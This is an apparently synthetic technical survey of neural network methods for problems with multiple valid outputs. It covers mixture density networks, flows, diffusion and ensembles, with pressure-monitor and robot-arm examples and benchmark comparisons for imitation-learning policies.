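| Problem | Equivalent designs per response | Ordinary training | Training through a forward network |
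|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of resonances | 120 | 0.603 | 0.311 |
| Filter-like response | 120 | 0.144 | 0.102 |
| Single-valued comparison | 1 | 0.0277 | 0.0083 |

The biggest relative improvement was on the single-valued problem, which has no branches to average. Some of the benefit must therefore come from measuring the error in the response, which is what matters in use, instead of in the design. The method halved the error for the resonances, but the remaining error was substantial.

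The result also depends on the forward network's accuracy. With only 4,000 examples, the error on the filter problem was 0.163 with the forward network and 0.151 without it. *Deep Learning-Enabled Invisible Electromagnetic Scattering Amplifier* (2026) also notes that the forward network's error limits the inverse network's accuracy. The inverse network may learn to return designs that only the forward network predicts will work. In another of Obeed and Jian's experiments, which updated both networks during the search for a design, 47% of the adjustments reduced the true error. When they regularly retrained the forward network on all the accumulated data, the figure rose to 92% on one problem and 79% on another. A developer should therefore test the finished inverse network on the real system or a trusted simulator, not on the forward network that trained it.

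### What the chosen branch leaves out

The training error is zero on every valid branch, so it doesn't determine which one the network learns. That may depend on the starting weights, and the network can learn different branches in different parts of the input range. It might learn a branch where the elbow hits a shelf, because the forward network predicts only the position of the hand. The developer can influence which branch it learns by limiting the elbow angle as above, or by adding a penalty to the training error for arm positions where the elbow hits the shelf.

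Training through a forward model does not remove the jump where a branch ends. On the arc from 70° to 15°, the arm still has to switch from elbow-down to elbow-up somewhere. Even if the network could represent the jump exactly, a real arm could not follow it. The developer has to keep the hand away from such places or program the switch deliberately.

DeMers and Kreutz-Delgado show how to recognise these places. They trained a classifier to identify the branch from the angles of three joints of a Puma industrial robot. It was right for more than 98% of 50,000 new positions, and all its errors were near the boundaries between branches. It made no errors on positions where a branch scored at least 0.8. A controller could use such a score to slow the arm or refuse a command near a boundary. DeMers and Kreutz-Delgado also trained a separate inverse network for each branch, which keeps every solution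 available during operation. These networks, which they had not yet optimised, missed by an average of 5.2 cm in a workspace with a radius of 92 cm.

For an estimator, the omitted branch may be the dangerous one. Suppose a developer trains the pressure network through a forward model that predicts the sensor reading from the pressure. Pressures of 0.30 and 0.90 both give the two-branch reading, so either output has zero training error. If the network learns to output 0.30, it will never report the high pressure. Checking its answer with the forward model will not reveal the omission, because 0.30 reproduces the reading.

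The one legitimate way to give a monitor a single output here is to change what it predicts. The developer can train it to return the highest pressure compatible with each reading, if someone knows the dangerous branch exists and can label the examples accordingly. The network would then return 0.90 at every two-branch reading. Because 5% of inputs have two branches, it would raise an alarm at about 1 reading in 20, and 49 out of 50 alarms would be false. Whether that is acceptable depends on the consequences of an alarm.

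## Models that return several outputs

A pressure monitor that always returns the highest possible value raises many false alarms. Operators could make better decisions if they knew that the pressure was either 0.30 or 0.90, with a 2% probability of 0.90. A *distributional model* can provide this information because it returns several candidate outputs, or a whole distribution, for each input.

An assessor's options depend on what the model returns. Some models return a *density*, a formula for p(t|x) that the assessor can use to calculate the probability of any range of outputs. Others return a finite list of candidates, usually without probabilities. Others return only random samples, so the assessor has to draw many and count how many fall in the range of interest to estimate its probability.

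### Mixture density networks

A mixture density network (MDN) describes the outputs for each input as a weighted sum of K bell curves, or *components*:

$$p(t\mid x)=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\alpha_k(x)\,\phi_k(t\mid x),\qquad \phi_k(t\mid x)=\frac{1}{(2\pi)^{d/2}\sigma_k(x)^d}\exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert t-\mu_k(x)\rVert^2}{2\sigma_k(x)^2}\right).$$

Here d is the number of quantities to predict, and α, μ and σ are the weight, centre and width of each component. An ordinary neural network calculates all three from the input, so its last layer has K(d + 2) raw outputs. Bishop converts these raw outputs, written h, as follows:

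$$\alpha_k=\frac{e^{h^{\alpha}_k}}{\sum_j e^{h^{\alpha}_j}},\qquad \sigma_k=e^{h^{\sigma}_k},\qquad \mu_k=h^{\mu}_k.$$

The first formula, known as softmax, makes the weights positive and their sum 1. The exponential keeps the widths positive, and the centres need no conversion. Training minimises the negative log-likelihood of the recorded outputs,

$$E=-\sum_n \ln\sum_{k=1}^{K}\alpha_k(x_n)\,\phi_k(t_n\mid x_n).$$

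With a single component of fixed width, this is squared error again, apart from constants. With several components, each record mainly affects the components near it. A component's share of the responsibility for a record is

$$r_k=\frac{\alpha_k\phi_k}{\sum_j\alpha_j\phi_j},$$

and training moves its centre by an amount proportional to r_k(t − μ_k)/σ_k². Suppose one component is centred at 0.35 and another at 0.80, both with a width of 0.05. A recorded pressure of 0.90 is 11 widths from the first centre and 2 from the second. The component at 0.80 has practically all the responsibility, so it moves towards 0.90 and gains weight, while the other centre stays where it is. Under squared error, the same record would have pulled the network's only output away from 0.30.

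An MDN's weights, centres and widths change continuously with the input, but it can still switch branches. On the arc where the robot arm has to change from elbow-down to elbow-up, one centre can stay near 240° and the other near 120° while the weight shifts between them, so neither centre has to pass through 180°, where the arm is straight.

Bishop trained MDNs with two components on the same 1,000 robot-arm positions as the ordinary networks. The best MDN, with 10 hidden units, had an RMS positioning error of 0.0053, compared with 0.0578 for the best ordinary network. Its errors stayed small even where both solutions were possible. To get one pair of angles from the distribution, one can take the centre of the component with the largest weight. In the parts of Bishop's artificial data with only one branch, the mean calculated from the MDN was also smoother and more accurate than the ordinary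 network's output, because the ordinary network had to fit all the branches with one curve.

The model needs at least as many components as the largest number of branches at any input. Extra components seem to do little harm. Bishop got almost the same results with five components as with three on the artificial data. *Multimodal Scientific Learning Beyond Diffusions and Flows* (Guilhoto, Kaushal and Perdikaris, 2026) tried 1 to 16 components on a similar problem with 1,000 examples. The fit stopped improving at about five components and did not get worse with more. Most of the extra components had weights near zero, but some duplicated others.

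Matching components to physical states is a useful check, but duplicate components make it harder. In a simulation by Guilhoto and colleagues, one of three masses attracted a particle, and each main component learned the paths to one mass. An assessor could similarly look for a component that corresponds to the stuck valve. A reasonable starting value for K is the number of equipment states that could affect the output, plus a few spares. Choosing K by overall fit alone could leave out a rare branch, because rare branches contribute little to the average.

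Bishop's components have the same width in every direction. Enough of them can approximate any distribution, but many may be needed if the solutions form a narrow slanting band, as they do when a change at one joint can compensate for a change at another. A full covariance matrix lets each component stretch and tilt. With d quantities to predict, each component then needs 1 + d + d(d + 1)/2 raw outputs, which is 15 for four quantities but 5,151 for a hundred.

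### The failure probability of a mixture

For one output and a failure boundary b, the probability of danger is the area under the mixture beyond b. The integral of a sum is the sum of the integrals, so

$$P(t>b\mid x)=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\alpha_k(x)\left[1-\Phi\!\left(\frac{b-\mu_k(x)}{\sigma_k(x)}\right)\right].$$

Each component contributes its own tail, multiplied by its weight. At the two-branch pressure reading, a perfectly trained MDN has weights of 0.98 and 0.02, centres of 0.30 and 0.90, and widths of 0.03. With the boundary at 0.80, this gives

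$$0.98\,[1-\Phi(16.7)]+0.02\,[1-\Phi(-3.33)]\approx 10^{-62}+0.02(0.9996)\approx 0.020.$$

The single bell curve gave 2 in 100 million for the same reading. Averaged over all inputs, 5% of which have two branches, the mixture gives the correct total of 1 in 1,000. Under Paven's definition, this danger would count as a failure if the display showed only the most probable pressure, but not if it showed both branches.

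The result is only as accurate as the weight of the dangerous component. A data set of 20,000 records has about 1,000 from two-branch readings, and about 20 of those have high pressure. This count varies by about 4.4 by chance, so even an ideal training method would get the weight wrong by about 22%. An error of that size is acceptable for choosing a safety integrity level, unless the estimate is near the edge of a band.

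Tail probabilities are less reliable if the boundary lies beyond every branch. With the boundary at 1.05, five widths above the upper centre, the formula gives a probability of about 6 in a billion. This estimate depends almost entirely on the assumed bell shape, because hardly any data set has records that far out.

A leftover component can also distort the estimate. For example, a component with a weight of 0.005, centered at 0.50 with a width of 0.30 at every reading, puts 0.08% of the probability beyond 0.80, which nearly doubles the true total of 0.1%. Guilhoto and colleagues suggest discarding components whose weight is below a small threshold, such as 0.01, when drawing samples. That would remove the leftover component, but also one that represents a real fault, such as a valve that sticks once in 200 times. In a safety assessment, someone should check the records behind a small component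 before deleting it.

### Faults in training an MDN

A high pressure of 0.90 is 20 widths from the lower centre, where the bell curve's height is proportional to e⁻²⁰⁰, or about 10⁻⁸⁷. In ordinary single precision, a computer rounds this to zero. If no other component is close, the program then takes the logarithm of zero and training breaks down. Guilhoto and colleagues avoid this with the log-sum-exp method, which works with the logarithms a_k of the terms and subtracts the largest before taking exponentials:

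$$\ln\sum_k e^{a_k}=\max_k a_k+\ln\sum_k e^{\,a_k-\max_j a_j}.$$

Training can also shrink a component's width towards zero. If the component's centre coincides with a recorded output, the loss for that record falls by ln 2, or 0.69, each time the width halves. Bishop's exponential keeps the width above zero, but the width can still become uselessly small. Bishop warns that sparse data can produce artificially small widths, so rare branches are most at risk. If the high-pressure component shrank to a width of 0.0005, its peak would be taller than the ordinary component's, and a program that picks the highest peak would report 0.90 every time. Picking the component with the largest weight avoids this error. Guilhoto and colleagues add a small constant to every width. The sensor's known noise is a natural choice for this constant, because no real branch can be narrower than the noise.

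The starting weights can also affect how well an MDN trains. In the square-root experiment, Baattrup and colleagues had to initialise their MDN manually, although it had only two components. Guilhoto and colleagues trained 12 MDNs from different starting weights on 50 examples of an inverse problem. The networks' test losses averaged 2.7, with a standard deviation of 1.8. With 10,000 examples, the standard deviation was 0.003.

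A component that starts far from all the data has almost no responsibility for any record, so training hardly corrects it. Two components that start close together get nearly the same corrections and may stay together. In both cases, the network can end up with too few working components, and then it either covers two branches with one wide bell curve or leaves one out. When a distributional model leaves out branches, the fault is called *mode collapse*. Winheim and colleagues describe it as a practical problem in training MDNs.

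To reduce the risk, the developer can start one centre near each group of outputs found in the data, for instance at 0.30 and 0.90, and repeat the training several times. It is a warning sign if the runs end with different numbers of branches.

### Networks that return a list

A *multiple-hypothesis network* returns M guesses for each input. Training corrects only the guess closest to the recorded output:

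$$E=\sum_n\min_{j}\lVert f_j(x_n)-t_n\rVert^2.$$

Each guess settles at the mean of the records that are closer to it than to any other guess. With two guesses, the best values at the two-branch pressure reading are 0.30 and 0.90. The network still averages, but only within each branch, where averaging does no harm.

The list contains no probabilities, but a developer can add an output that estimates how often each guess is the closest. The list can also miss a very rare branch. If the valve stuck less than about once in 600 times at this reading, the average error would be lower with both guesses inside the ordinary scatter around 0.30 than with one of them at the stuck-valve value.

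A guess that starts far from the data is never the closest, so training never corrects it. A common remedy is to give the other guesses a small share of each correction. This can be dangerous when a branch is rare. Suppose the closest guess gets 95% of each correction and the other gets 5%. Ordinary readings are so much more common that they pull the second guess down from 0.90 to about 0.47, below the boundary of 0.80. The list then has two safe pressures, one of which never occurs.

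*Modal regression* looks for the peaks of p(t|x). In the version by Pan and colleagues, the network takes an input together with a candidate output and returns a single number g(x, t). Training minimises

$$g(x,t)^2+\left(\frac{\partial g(x,t)}{\partial t}+1\right)^2$$

over the recorded pairs. The first term makes g zero at recorded outputs. The second makes g fall there with a slope of −1, since otherwise g could simply be zero everywhere. To make a prediction, one tries many values of t and keeps those for which both terms are small. Between two branches, g has to rise before it can fall through zero again, so it also crosses zero on the way up. The slope is positive at that crossing, which makes the second term greater than 1, and the search rejects it.

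Modal regression doesn't require the number of branches in advance. But it gives no probabilities, and trying every candidate output is practical only when there are one or two output quantities.

### Classification over bins

A classifier over output bins has a softmax output q_j for each bin, and its loss for a record is −ln q_j for the bin that contains the recorded output. If a bin edge lies at the failure boundary, the failure probability is the sum of the outputs for all bins beyond that edge. This requires no assumption about the shape of the branches.

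Softmax never returns exactly zero. If 20 bins lie beyond the boundary and each has a leftover probability of 1 in 100,000, their total is 2 in 10,000. That alone exceeds the upper limit for safety integrity level 4. The loss also ignores the distance between bins, so the predicted probabilities can be erratic where records are few. The model cannot represent outputs outside the range of the bins, so the developer should add an open-ended bin at each end.

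### Normalising flows and invertible networks

Ting points out that forcing a mixture of bell curves onto data of another shape may bias the results. A *normalising flow* doesn't assume a shape. It learns an invertible function f that turns the recorded outputs into Gaussian noise. Running the function backwards turns new noise into outputs. The density is

$$p(t\mid x)=p_Z\big(f(t;x)\big)\left|\det\frac{\partial f}{\partial t}\right|,$$

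where p_Z is the density of the noise and the determinant measures how much f stretches the space around t. Apart from a constant, the loss for one record is

$$\tfrac12\lVert f(t;x)\rVert^2-\ln\left|\det\frac{\partial f}{\partial t}\right|.$$

The first term pulls the records towards the centre of the noise distribution, and the second stops f from mapping them all to one point.

To keep f easy to invert, many flows split the output quantities into two groups, u₁ and u₂, and change one group at a time:

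$$v_1=u_1e^{a(u_2)}+c(u_2),\qquad v_2=u_2.$$

Ordinary networks calculate a and c from u₂. Since the layer leaves u₂ unchanged, one can recalculate a and c when running the layer in reverse and solve for u₁. The next layer changes the other group.

An *invertible neural network* (INN) uses similar layers but learns the forward problem. For a robot arm, it turns the joint settings into the hand's position plus some extra numbers, which hold the information that the position leaves out. Training can use squared error for the position because the forward problem has only one answer. A penalty makes the extra numbers resemble Gaussian noise. To solve the inverse problem, one runs the network backwards from the target with random values for the extra numbers. A *conditional INN* is a normalising flow that also takes the target as an input.

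All these models have difficulty with separate branches, because a continuous function cannot map a connected range of noise values onto two disconnected sets of outputs. In the pressure example, the function has to map noise values below 2.05 to pressures near 0.30 and those above 2.05 to pressures near 0.90. If it climbs from one branch to the other over a noise interval of 0.05, about 0.24% of the samples fall in between, at impossible pressures. That is about an eighth of the dangerous branch's probability. An assessor should therefore examine the predicted density between the branches, especially if the failure boundary lies there.

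*Stabilizing Invertible Neural Networks Using Mixture Models* (2020) instead starts from noise with several peaks, whose probabilities depend on the input. In its robot-arm experiment, this worked well for targets with several branches, while ordinary Gaussian noise was enough for targets with only one.

### Diffusion and flow matching

During training, a *diffusion model* adds noise to the recorded outputs step by step until only noise is left, and a network learns to predict that noise. To generate an output, the model starts with random noise and uses the network repeatedly to remove it.

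*Flow matching* is a related method with a simpler formula. One draws a recorded output t and a random noise value z, and picks a point on the straight line between them, u = (1 − τ)z + τt, with τ between 0 and 1. The network v learns the direction of travel by minimising

$$\lVert v(u,\tau,x)-(t-z)\rVert^2.$$

The network is trained with squared error, so it again learns a conditional mean. But here the mean is the average direction at a particular point and time, and following these directions in small steps produces samples from the correct distribution. At the start, the noise value gives no information about the branch, so the mean direction points towards the average of all outputs. Later, as the point gets closer to one branch, the direction turns towards that branch.

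The small steps are essential because the first mean direction for the pressure vessel is 0.312 − z. A program that covered the whole distance in one step would arrive at z + (0.312 − z) = 0.312 every time, which is the same misleading average as before. According to Guilhoto and colleagues, these models typically use 20 to 100 network evaluations per sample, whereas an MDN needs one for the whole distribution. A developer who reduces the number of steps to save time should check that the branches are still separate.

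Diffusion and flow-matching models normally provide only samples. Estimating a probability of 2% to within about a tenth of its value takes about 4,900 samples at each input, and estimating a probability of 1 in 10,000 with the same relative precision takes about a million. Running a flow-matching model backwards gives a density, but Guilhoto and colleagues note that this can take hundreds of network evaluations for each value. Drawing more samples also doesn't correct errors in the model. Guilhoto and colleagues cite theoretical results showing that these models can learn the shape of each branch well and still get the relative probabilities of distant branches wrong.

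Comparisons often include two older generators. A *conditional variational autoencoder* (cVAE) compresses outputs into noise-like codes and reconstructs them under a squared-error loss, so it can produce averages of valid outputs. A *generative adversarial network* (GAN) trains a generator to produce outputs that a second network cannot distinguish from real ones. GANs are prone to mode collapse because the generator can succeed with outputs from only some of the branches. Newer versions based on the Wasserstein distance reduce this problem.

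### An ensemble trained as a set

DENSE, the 2026 method by Winheim and colleagues, trains all members of an ensemble together instead of separately. It pairs every prediction with its input, does the same for the recorded outputs, and minimises the distance between the two sets of points. The distance is a modified Cramér–von Mises distance, of the form

$$D^2=K_1\left(D_{PP}-2D_{PR}+D_{RR}\right)+K_2D_{\text{mean}}.$$

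P is the set of predicted points and R is the set of recorded points. The first and third terms in the bracket compare points within each set, and the second compares points between the sets. The last term compares the two sets' means. If all members returned the average, the predicted points would form one line through the gap between the branches, and the distance would be large. In a test with two branches and two members, each member learned one branch.

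All members count equally, so an ensemble of M networks can't represent a probability between zero and 1/M. DENSE would need at least 50 networks to represent the stuck valve's 2% probability. The published tests used two to five networks, on problems with one input, one output and equally common branches. The members also disagree where training data are missing, and a user can't tell this apart from disagreement caused by branches.

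DENSE fitted the two-branch data about as well as LipNet, a single network that returns a fixed number of candidate values. The average loss was 354 for DENSE and 350 for LipNet, but DENSE took 29 seconds to train, compared with 3 for LipNet. DENSE's training sometimes gets stuck in a poor solution, and the amount of computation grows with the square of the number of points. DENSE is easy to implement and doesn't require the user to specify the number or shape of the branches, but it is not yet suitable for estimating small failure probabilities.

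### Comparisons on inverse problems

The early comparisons used small simulated problems, for which researchers could calculate the correct distribution. *Analyzing Inverse Problems with Invertible Neural Networks* (2018) tested models on a simulated arm with three joints on a sliding base. The arm's four settings determine two coordinates, so each target has a continuous range of solutions. Putting the models' answers back into the forward equations gave an average squared error of 0.0139 for the INN and 0.0368 for a cVAE.

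*Benchmarking Invertible Architectures on Inverse Problems* (Kruse, Ardizzone and colleagues, 2021) compared ten models on a similar arm, including an MDN, and measured the mismatch between each model's samples and the correct distribution. The MDN had the lowest mismatch, 0.007, followed by the conditional INN with 0.015 and the INN with 0.025. *ISR* (2024) repeated the test for the two invertible networks and got nearly the same values, 0.016 and 0.026. The MDN needed full covariance matrices for its result and was much slower, taking 601 milliseconds against 11 for the conditional INN. On a second problem, recovering how someone threw an object from where it landed, the three models were nearly equal, at 0.047 to 0.048. The cVAE collapsed to an average trajectory and had a mismatch of 4.4.

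Ren, Padilla and Malof (2020), in *Benchmarking Deep Inverse Models over time, and the Neural-Adjoint method*, measured the error of the best of 200 samples from each model. On the arm, the average squared error of the best sample was 8.8 × 10⁻⁷ for the conditional INN and 1.8 × 10⁻⁵ for the MDN, although the MDN matched the correct distribution better. A search through a learned forward model, with a penalty for leaving the range of the training data, had an even lower error of 6.6 × 10⁻⁷. The ranking changed with the number of samples. A designer who can test many candidates and keep the best may therefore prefer a different model from an assessor who needs probabilities.

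Ren and colleagues also tested a tandem network, which returns only one solution. Its squared error on the arm was small (5.4 × 10⁻⁴), but its mismatch with the correct distribution was 2.7, compared with 0.03 for the MDN.

More recently, Baattrup and colleagues compared MDNs with newer generators on the square-root problem. They scored each predicted distribution against the true value, where lower is better. The MDN scored 1.286, a normalising flow 1.285, a network with a single bell curve for each input 1.509, and an ordinary squared-error network 2.487. When they averaged the flow's samples into one prediction, its score rose to 2.486, so a user who keeps only the mean of a good distributional model loses its advantage over the squared-error network.

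Guilhoto and colleagues compared MDNs with flow matching on several problems, including inverting a noisy sine-like curve and predicting the path of a system with a hidden parameter. The table gives the average negative log-likelihood on test data, so lower is better.

| Training examples | Inverse curve, MDN | Inverse curve, flow matching | Hidden parameter, MDN | Hidden parameter, flow matching |
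|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2.73 | 16.71 | 87.3 | 665.9 |
| 200 | 0.72 | 1.36 | 50.6 | 16.1 |
| 500 | 0.24 | 0.12 | 3.4 | −9.5 |
| 10,000 | −0.040 | −0.049 | −13.9 | −14.0 |

They present the results as an argument for MDNs when data are scarce, but their numbers support this only for very small data sets. Flow matching did better from 200 examples upwards on one problem and from 500 on the other, though the two models were almost level by 10,000. The result also depends on the network, since with a smaller one on the inverse curve, the MDN did better from 1,000 examples upwards. The MDN also did better on all three versions of a third problem, a particle attracted by three masses.

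A model can have a good average likelihood and still make an error that matters for safety. Even with 10,000 examples, flow matching put too much probability between the branches of the inverse curve. If a monitor's failure boundary lies in such a gap, the MDN could be the better choice despite its slightly worse average likelihood.

*How well do generative models solve inverse problems?* (Krüger, Materne and colleagues, 2026) compared flow matching with an INN, a Wasserstein GAN and a Bayesian search. Each method had to produce values for six design parameters that would give a gas-turbine combustor three required properties. One simulation takes about 96 core hours, so the researchers replaced the simulator with networks trained on 1,000 simulated designs and tested on another 295. With 5,000 training examples, the average error in one property, the unevenness of the fuel–air mixture, was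 0.0063 for flow matching, 0.018 for the INN, 0.023 for the GAN and 0.059 for the Bayesian search. Flow matching had the lowest error for every combination of property and training-set size except one, in which the GAN did better with 100 examples. The study didn't include an MDN, and it compared the variety of the designs without a known correct distribution to check them against.

Several specialised solvers now exist for robot arms. According to *Generalized Inverse Kinematics via Conditional Flow* (2026), IKFlow uses a normalising flow to generate varied solutions quickly, and IKDiffuser extends the approach to robots with several hands. Both mainly handle single targets without obstacles. For a soft robot, *LOInK* (2026) reports an average positioning error of 0.44 mm for its own method and 1.42 mm for IKFlow over 2,000 targets. The largest errors were 35 mm and 44 mm respectively, so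 each solution still needs checking even when the average error is low.

A rigid arm with known geometry may not need a learned model. Yuan, Wan and Harada (2025) note in *IKSel* that a general arm with six rotating joints has at most 16 solutions, and that exact solvers can list them for many designs. Where no exact formula exists, their method looks up stored joint settings near the target and refines them numerically. They avoid generative networks because these usually take more than tens of milliseconds.

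None of these comparisons measured how well a model recovers a branch with a probability of 1% or 2%, so their rankings are weak evidence about which model would best handle the stuck valve. A developer should test the chosen model on simulated data with a branch that rare.

### Choosing a model

Guilhoto and colleagues recommend MDNs for up to about 20 output quantities and fewer than 10,000 training examples. The pressure monitor fits this description and also needs tail probabilities, so an MDN or a classifier over bins is the natural choice. A design tool with many output quantities and a reliable simulator can use flow matching, because bad samples can be caught by running them through the simulator and then rejected. The data requirements in the table are rough, and all of them are higher when a branch is rare.

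| Model | What the assessor gets | Output quantities | Branches | Training data | Tail probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture density network | Density | Up to about 20 | A few, well separated | Can work with a few hundred examples | Yes, from a formula |
| Classification over bins | Density in steps | One or two | Any number wider than a bin | Many records per bin | Yes, but leftover probabilities set a lower limit |
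| Multiple-hypothesis network | Finite list | Few or many | No more than the number of guesses | Enough for each guess to win records | No |
| Modal regression | Finite list | One or two | Number need not be known | Enough to form clear peaks | No |
| Normalising flow or conditional INN | Density and samples | Few to moderately many | Several, with possible bridges | Hundreds to thousands | Yes, after checking the gaps |
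| Diffusion or flow matching | Samples | Many | Many, with possible bridges | From about 500 in small problems | Only by counting many samples |
| DENSE | Finite list with equal weights | One in published tests | No more than the number of members | Small sets, because the cost grows quickly | Only down to one divided by the number of members |

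## Whether distributional models are needed in robot and driving tasks

A distributional model usually takes longer to run than an ordinary network, so a developer wants to know whether the task needs one. Researchers have argued about this most in *imitation learning*, where a program, called a *policy*, learns to control a robot or a car from recordings of people doing the task. In the simplest version, *behavioural cloning*, the policy learns to predict the person's action from what the sensors recorded at that moment. Many policies predict a short sequence of actions, carry out the first few and then predict again.

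If some drivers pass an obstacle on the left and others on the right, a *regression policy*, trained on squared error, should learn to average the two and drive into the obstacle. The standard argument is that developers should therefore use *generative policies*, such as diffusion or flow-matching models, which sample an action from a distribution. *MARS Policy* (2026) restates this argument for robots, and *Diffusion-2BC* (Machado and Antonelo, 2026) applies it to cars at junctions. The argument holds only if the recordings contain contradictory actions for inputs the network cannot tell apart. Recent experiments suggest that this is less common than people thought.

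### Tasks where regression fails

Datres and colleagues tested policies on four simulated navigation tasks, in which each policy had to plan a whole path at once from a single picture. The regression policy's paths ran between the valid routes, and it never succeeded. With two routes, a flow policy succeeded 94% of the time and a diffusion policy every time. With 16 routes, the generative policies found nearly all of them but succeeded in only 34–52% of attempts, so representing the different routes was necessary for success but did not guarantee it.

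In one experiment, a surgical robot had to grasp tissue on either side of a sensitive area. Each policy learned from 90 demonstrations, 45 for each side, and then had 20 attempts. The regression policy moved toward the sensitive area all 20 times. A flow policy succeeded 19 times and used both sides. Another generative policy had learned to use only one side, but still succeeded 17 times.

Machado and Antonelo used a benchmark called Claw, where the policy must pick a point on any one of several shapes in an image. The average distance to the nearest shape was 4.02 for regression and 0.68 for diffusion. But researchers designed all of these tasks to have several valid actions, so we can learn little from the results about how often ordinary tasks have more than one.

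### What produces the gains on standard benchmarks

In *Much Ado About Noising*, Pan, Anantharaman and colleagues (2025) compared regression and flow policies on 28 common benchmarks. They used the same network architectures for both because they suspected that earlier comparisons had given the generative policies better ones. To turn a flow network into a regression network, they set its noise and time inputs to zero and trained it on squared error.

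Regression came within 5% of flow on most benchmarks. The clear gaps were in a few tasks that need high precision. The table shows the best result from three architectures when the policies received measured positions instead of images. It includes a two-step policy, MIP, which the researchers designed to find the source of the gains.

| Task | Regression | Flow | MIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push-T (pushing a T-shaped block into place) | 95% | 98% | 97% |
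| Kitchen (four subtasks in any order) | 98% | 100% | 100% |
| Transport, skilled demonstrators | 68% | 88% | 80% |
| Transport, demonstrators of mixed skill | 28% | 52% | 62% |
| Tool-Hang (a precise insertion) | 68% | 86% | 92% |

Researchers usually cite Push-T and Kitchen as tasks with several valid actions, and regression did almost as well as flow on both. With camera images as input, regression did better than flow on Transport with skilled demonstrators (94% against 84%) but fell further behind on Tool-Hang.

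Pan and colleagues then looked for branches in the flow policies' outputs. In Push-T, they put the block in a symmetrical position, where going left or right is equally good, but the sampled actions formed a single cluster. They also had the robot carry out the average of 64 sampled actions, which should often fail if the samples come from distinct branches. The success rate fell only from 97% to 95% on Push-T and from 80% to 76% on Tool-Hang.

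In a third test, they replaced the human demonstrations with recordings of a trained policy whose noise was fixed at zero, so that each observation had only one action. Flow still did better than regression, by 72% to 64%, but with the human demonstrations it had led by 78% to 58%. The gap shrank by more than half, though Pan and colleagues say only that it shrank somewhat. Variation between human demonstrations may therefore explain a good part of flow's original lead.

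MIP runs the network twice. Its training loss for an observation o and a recorded action a is

$$\lVert\pi(o,0,0)-a\rVert^2+\lVert\pi(o,\;0.9a+0.1z,\;0.9)-a\rVert^2,$$

where z is random noise and the last input tells the network which pass it is on. In operation, the first pass produces a draft action, and the second receives 0.9 times this draft and refines it. Both terms are squared errors, so MIP does not learn a distribution. On Tool-Hang, in a comparison averaged over three architectures, it succeeded 80% of the time. A version with noise but only one pass managed 54%, as did a version with two passes but no noise. Pan and colleagues conclude that the gains of generative policies come from combining noise in training with repeated, separately trained computation. They found that this keeps actions closer to those the experts took in similar situations, but they cannot yet explain why.

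MIP does not prevent averaging. Suppose the valid actions are −1 and +1, and they are equally common. The first pass returns 0, and by symmetry the best second-pass output given that 0 is also 0. MIP's success therefore shows that these benchmarks seldom require a policy to choose one valid action instead of averaging several, but it is not evidence about tasks that do.

### How few choices the benchmarks contain

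Datres and colleagues applied their diagnostic for counting branches to the demonstrations themselves. Over the next 30 actions, they found an average of 1.01 branches in Push-T, 1.03 in LIBERO, 1.07 in Meta-World (like LIBERO, a large collection of robot tasks), 1.16 in a block-pushing task and 1.23 in Kitchen.

They describe regression as competitive on these benchmarks, which is fair for some of them. On LIBERO, regression succeeded 93.6% of the time and flow 92.3%. On Meta-World, regression reached 58%, while the best generative policy reached 74% and flow 34%. In Kitchen with camera images, regression completed an average of 0.53 of the four subtasks by the end of training, and flow completed 2.33. Because the data has so few branches, differences this large probably have more to do with how well each policy trained than with averaging.

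Datres and colleagues suggest that the remaining ambiguity may occur mostly at the start of a task or where routes divide. Once a robot's hand has moved slightly to the left, the demonstrations from similar positions mostly continue to the left. A regression policy that starts between two routes may therefore drift towards one of them and then follow it. But this doesn't always happen in time. The surgical robot's regression policy failed all 20 times, even though the robot made a new prediction after every two actions.

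### Why a regression policy can avoid averaging

A regression policy can also avoid averaging when its inputs are so detailed that no observation occurs twice. Suppose a developer has 200 recordings of cars passing the obstacle, each with a slightly different speed, position and camera image. A flexible network can then return "left" near one recording and "right" near another, with a sharp change in between. According to Pan and colleagues, both regression and flow policies do this in high-dimensional tasks. They use this to explain why their regression policies, which make no random choices, completed the Kitchen subtasks in about as many different orders as their flow policies did.

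Some details of an observation indicate the action. If the car is already steering left, for instance, the driver has probably chosen to go left. Other details, such as the position of a shadow, only identify the recording. A network that relies on the shadow has memorised a coincidence in the training data, and its output for a new observation may be wrong.

Chew Chia, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of sparse data on diffusion models in *Explicitly capturing demonstrator multi-modality for distillation into diffusion policies*. Their artificial observations had 16 numbers, only one of which mattered, and each observation had four equally common branches. When they trained a model on 1,000 examples, each with its own observation, it returned only one branch at each training observation, and drawing 100 samples instead of 10 hardly helped. When the 1,000 examples consisted of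 10 observations with 100 actions each, the model returned all four branches evenly. With 100,000 examples, it recovered the branches even without repeated observations.

So the two sides of the dispute mostly describe different data. Regression averages the valid outputs when the recordings are dense enough to include different outputs for similar inputs, and even a diffusion model may produce only one of the valid outputs when the recordings are sparse.

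However, sparse data do not make a policy safe. Chew Chia and colleagues also tested the models on new observations, some far from any training example. For 58% of these, the model trained without repeated observations put fewer than 15 of its 1,000 samples in any valid range. This happened less than 1% of the time for the models trained with repeated observations.

A regression policy might get worse as a developer collects more demonstrations. With enough data, demonstrations with similar inputs start to show different actions, and the best fit moves towards the average of those actions. A developer whose regression policy works with 200 demonstrations should therefore test it again after collecting 20,000.

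### How generative policies lose branches

Datres and colleagues identify two reasons why a generative policy may not return all the branches in its training data. One applies to conditional variational autoencoders. A penalty of strength β keeps their codes close to a standard distribution, which limits the information a code can carry about the action to an amount proportional to 1/β. A code needs ln 4, or about 1.39, units of information to distinguish four equally common routes. In the task with four routes, the policy succeeded 94% of the time with β = 0.01 but never with β = 0.04. ACT, a well-known robot policy of this type, uses β = 10 by default, and Datres and colleagues expect this value to produce a single branch in most cases.

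The other reason applies to flow and diffusion models, which turn noise into actions with a continuous function. If N branches each have a probability above τ, then

$$L\,B \;\ge\; (N-1)\,\frac{\Delta}{2}\,\varphi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(\tau)\right),$$

where L is the greatest steepness of the function, B is the probability of an output that belongs to no branch, Δ is the smallest distance between branches, and φ is the height of the standard bell curve. In the earlier pressure example, the function climbed 0.60 over a noise interval of 0.05, so L is 12. With τ = 0.02, the formula gives a B of at least 0.12%, and the actual figure was 0.24%. Some training methods deliberately limit the steepness to make a network more stable. Such a method either increases the probability of impossible outputs or makes the model drop branches.

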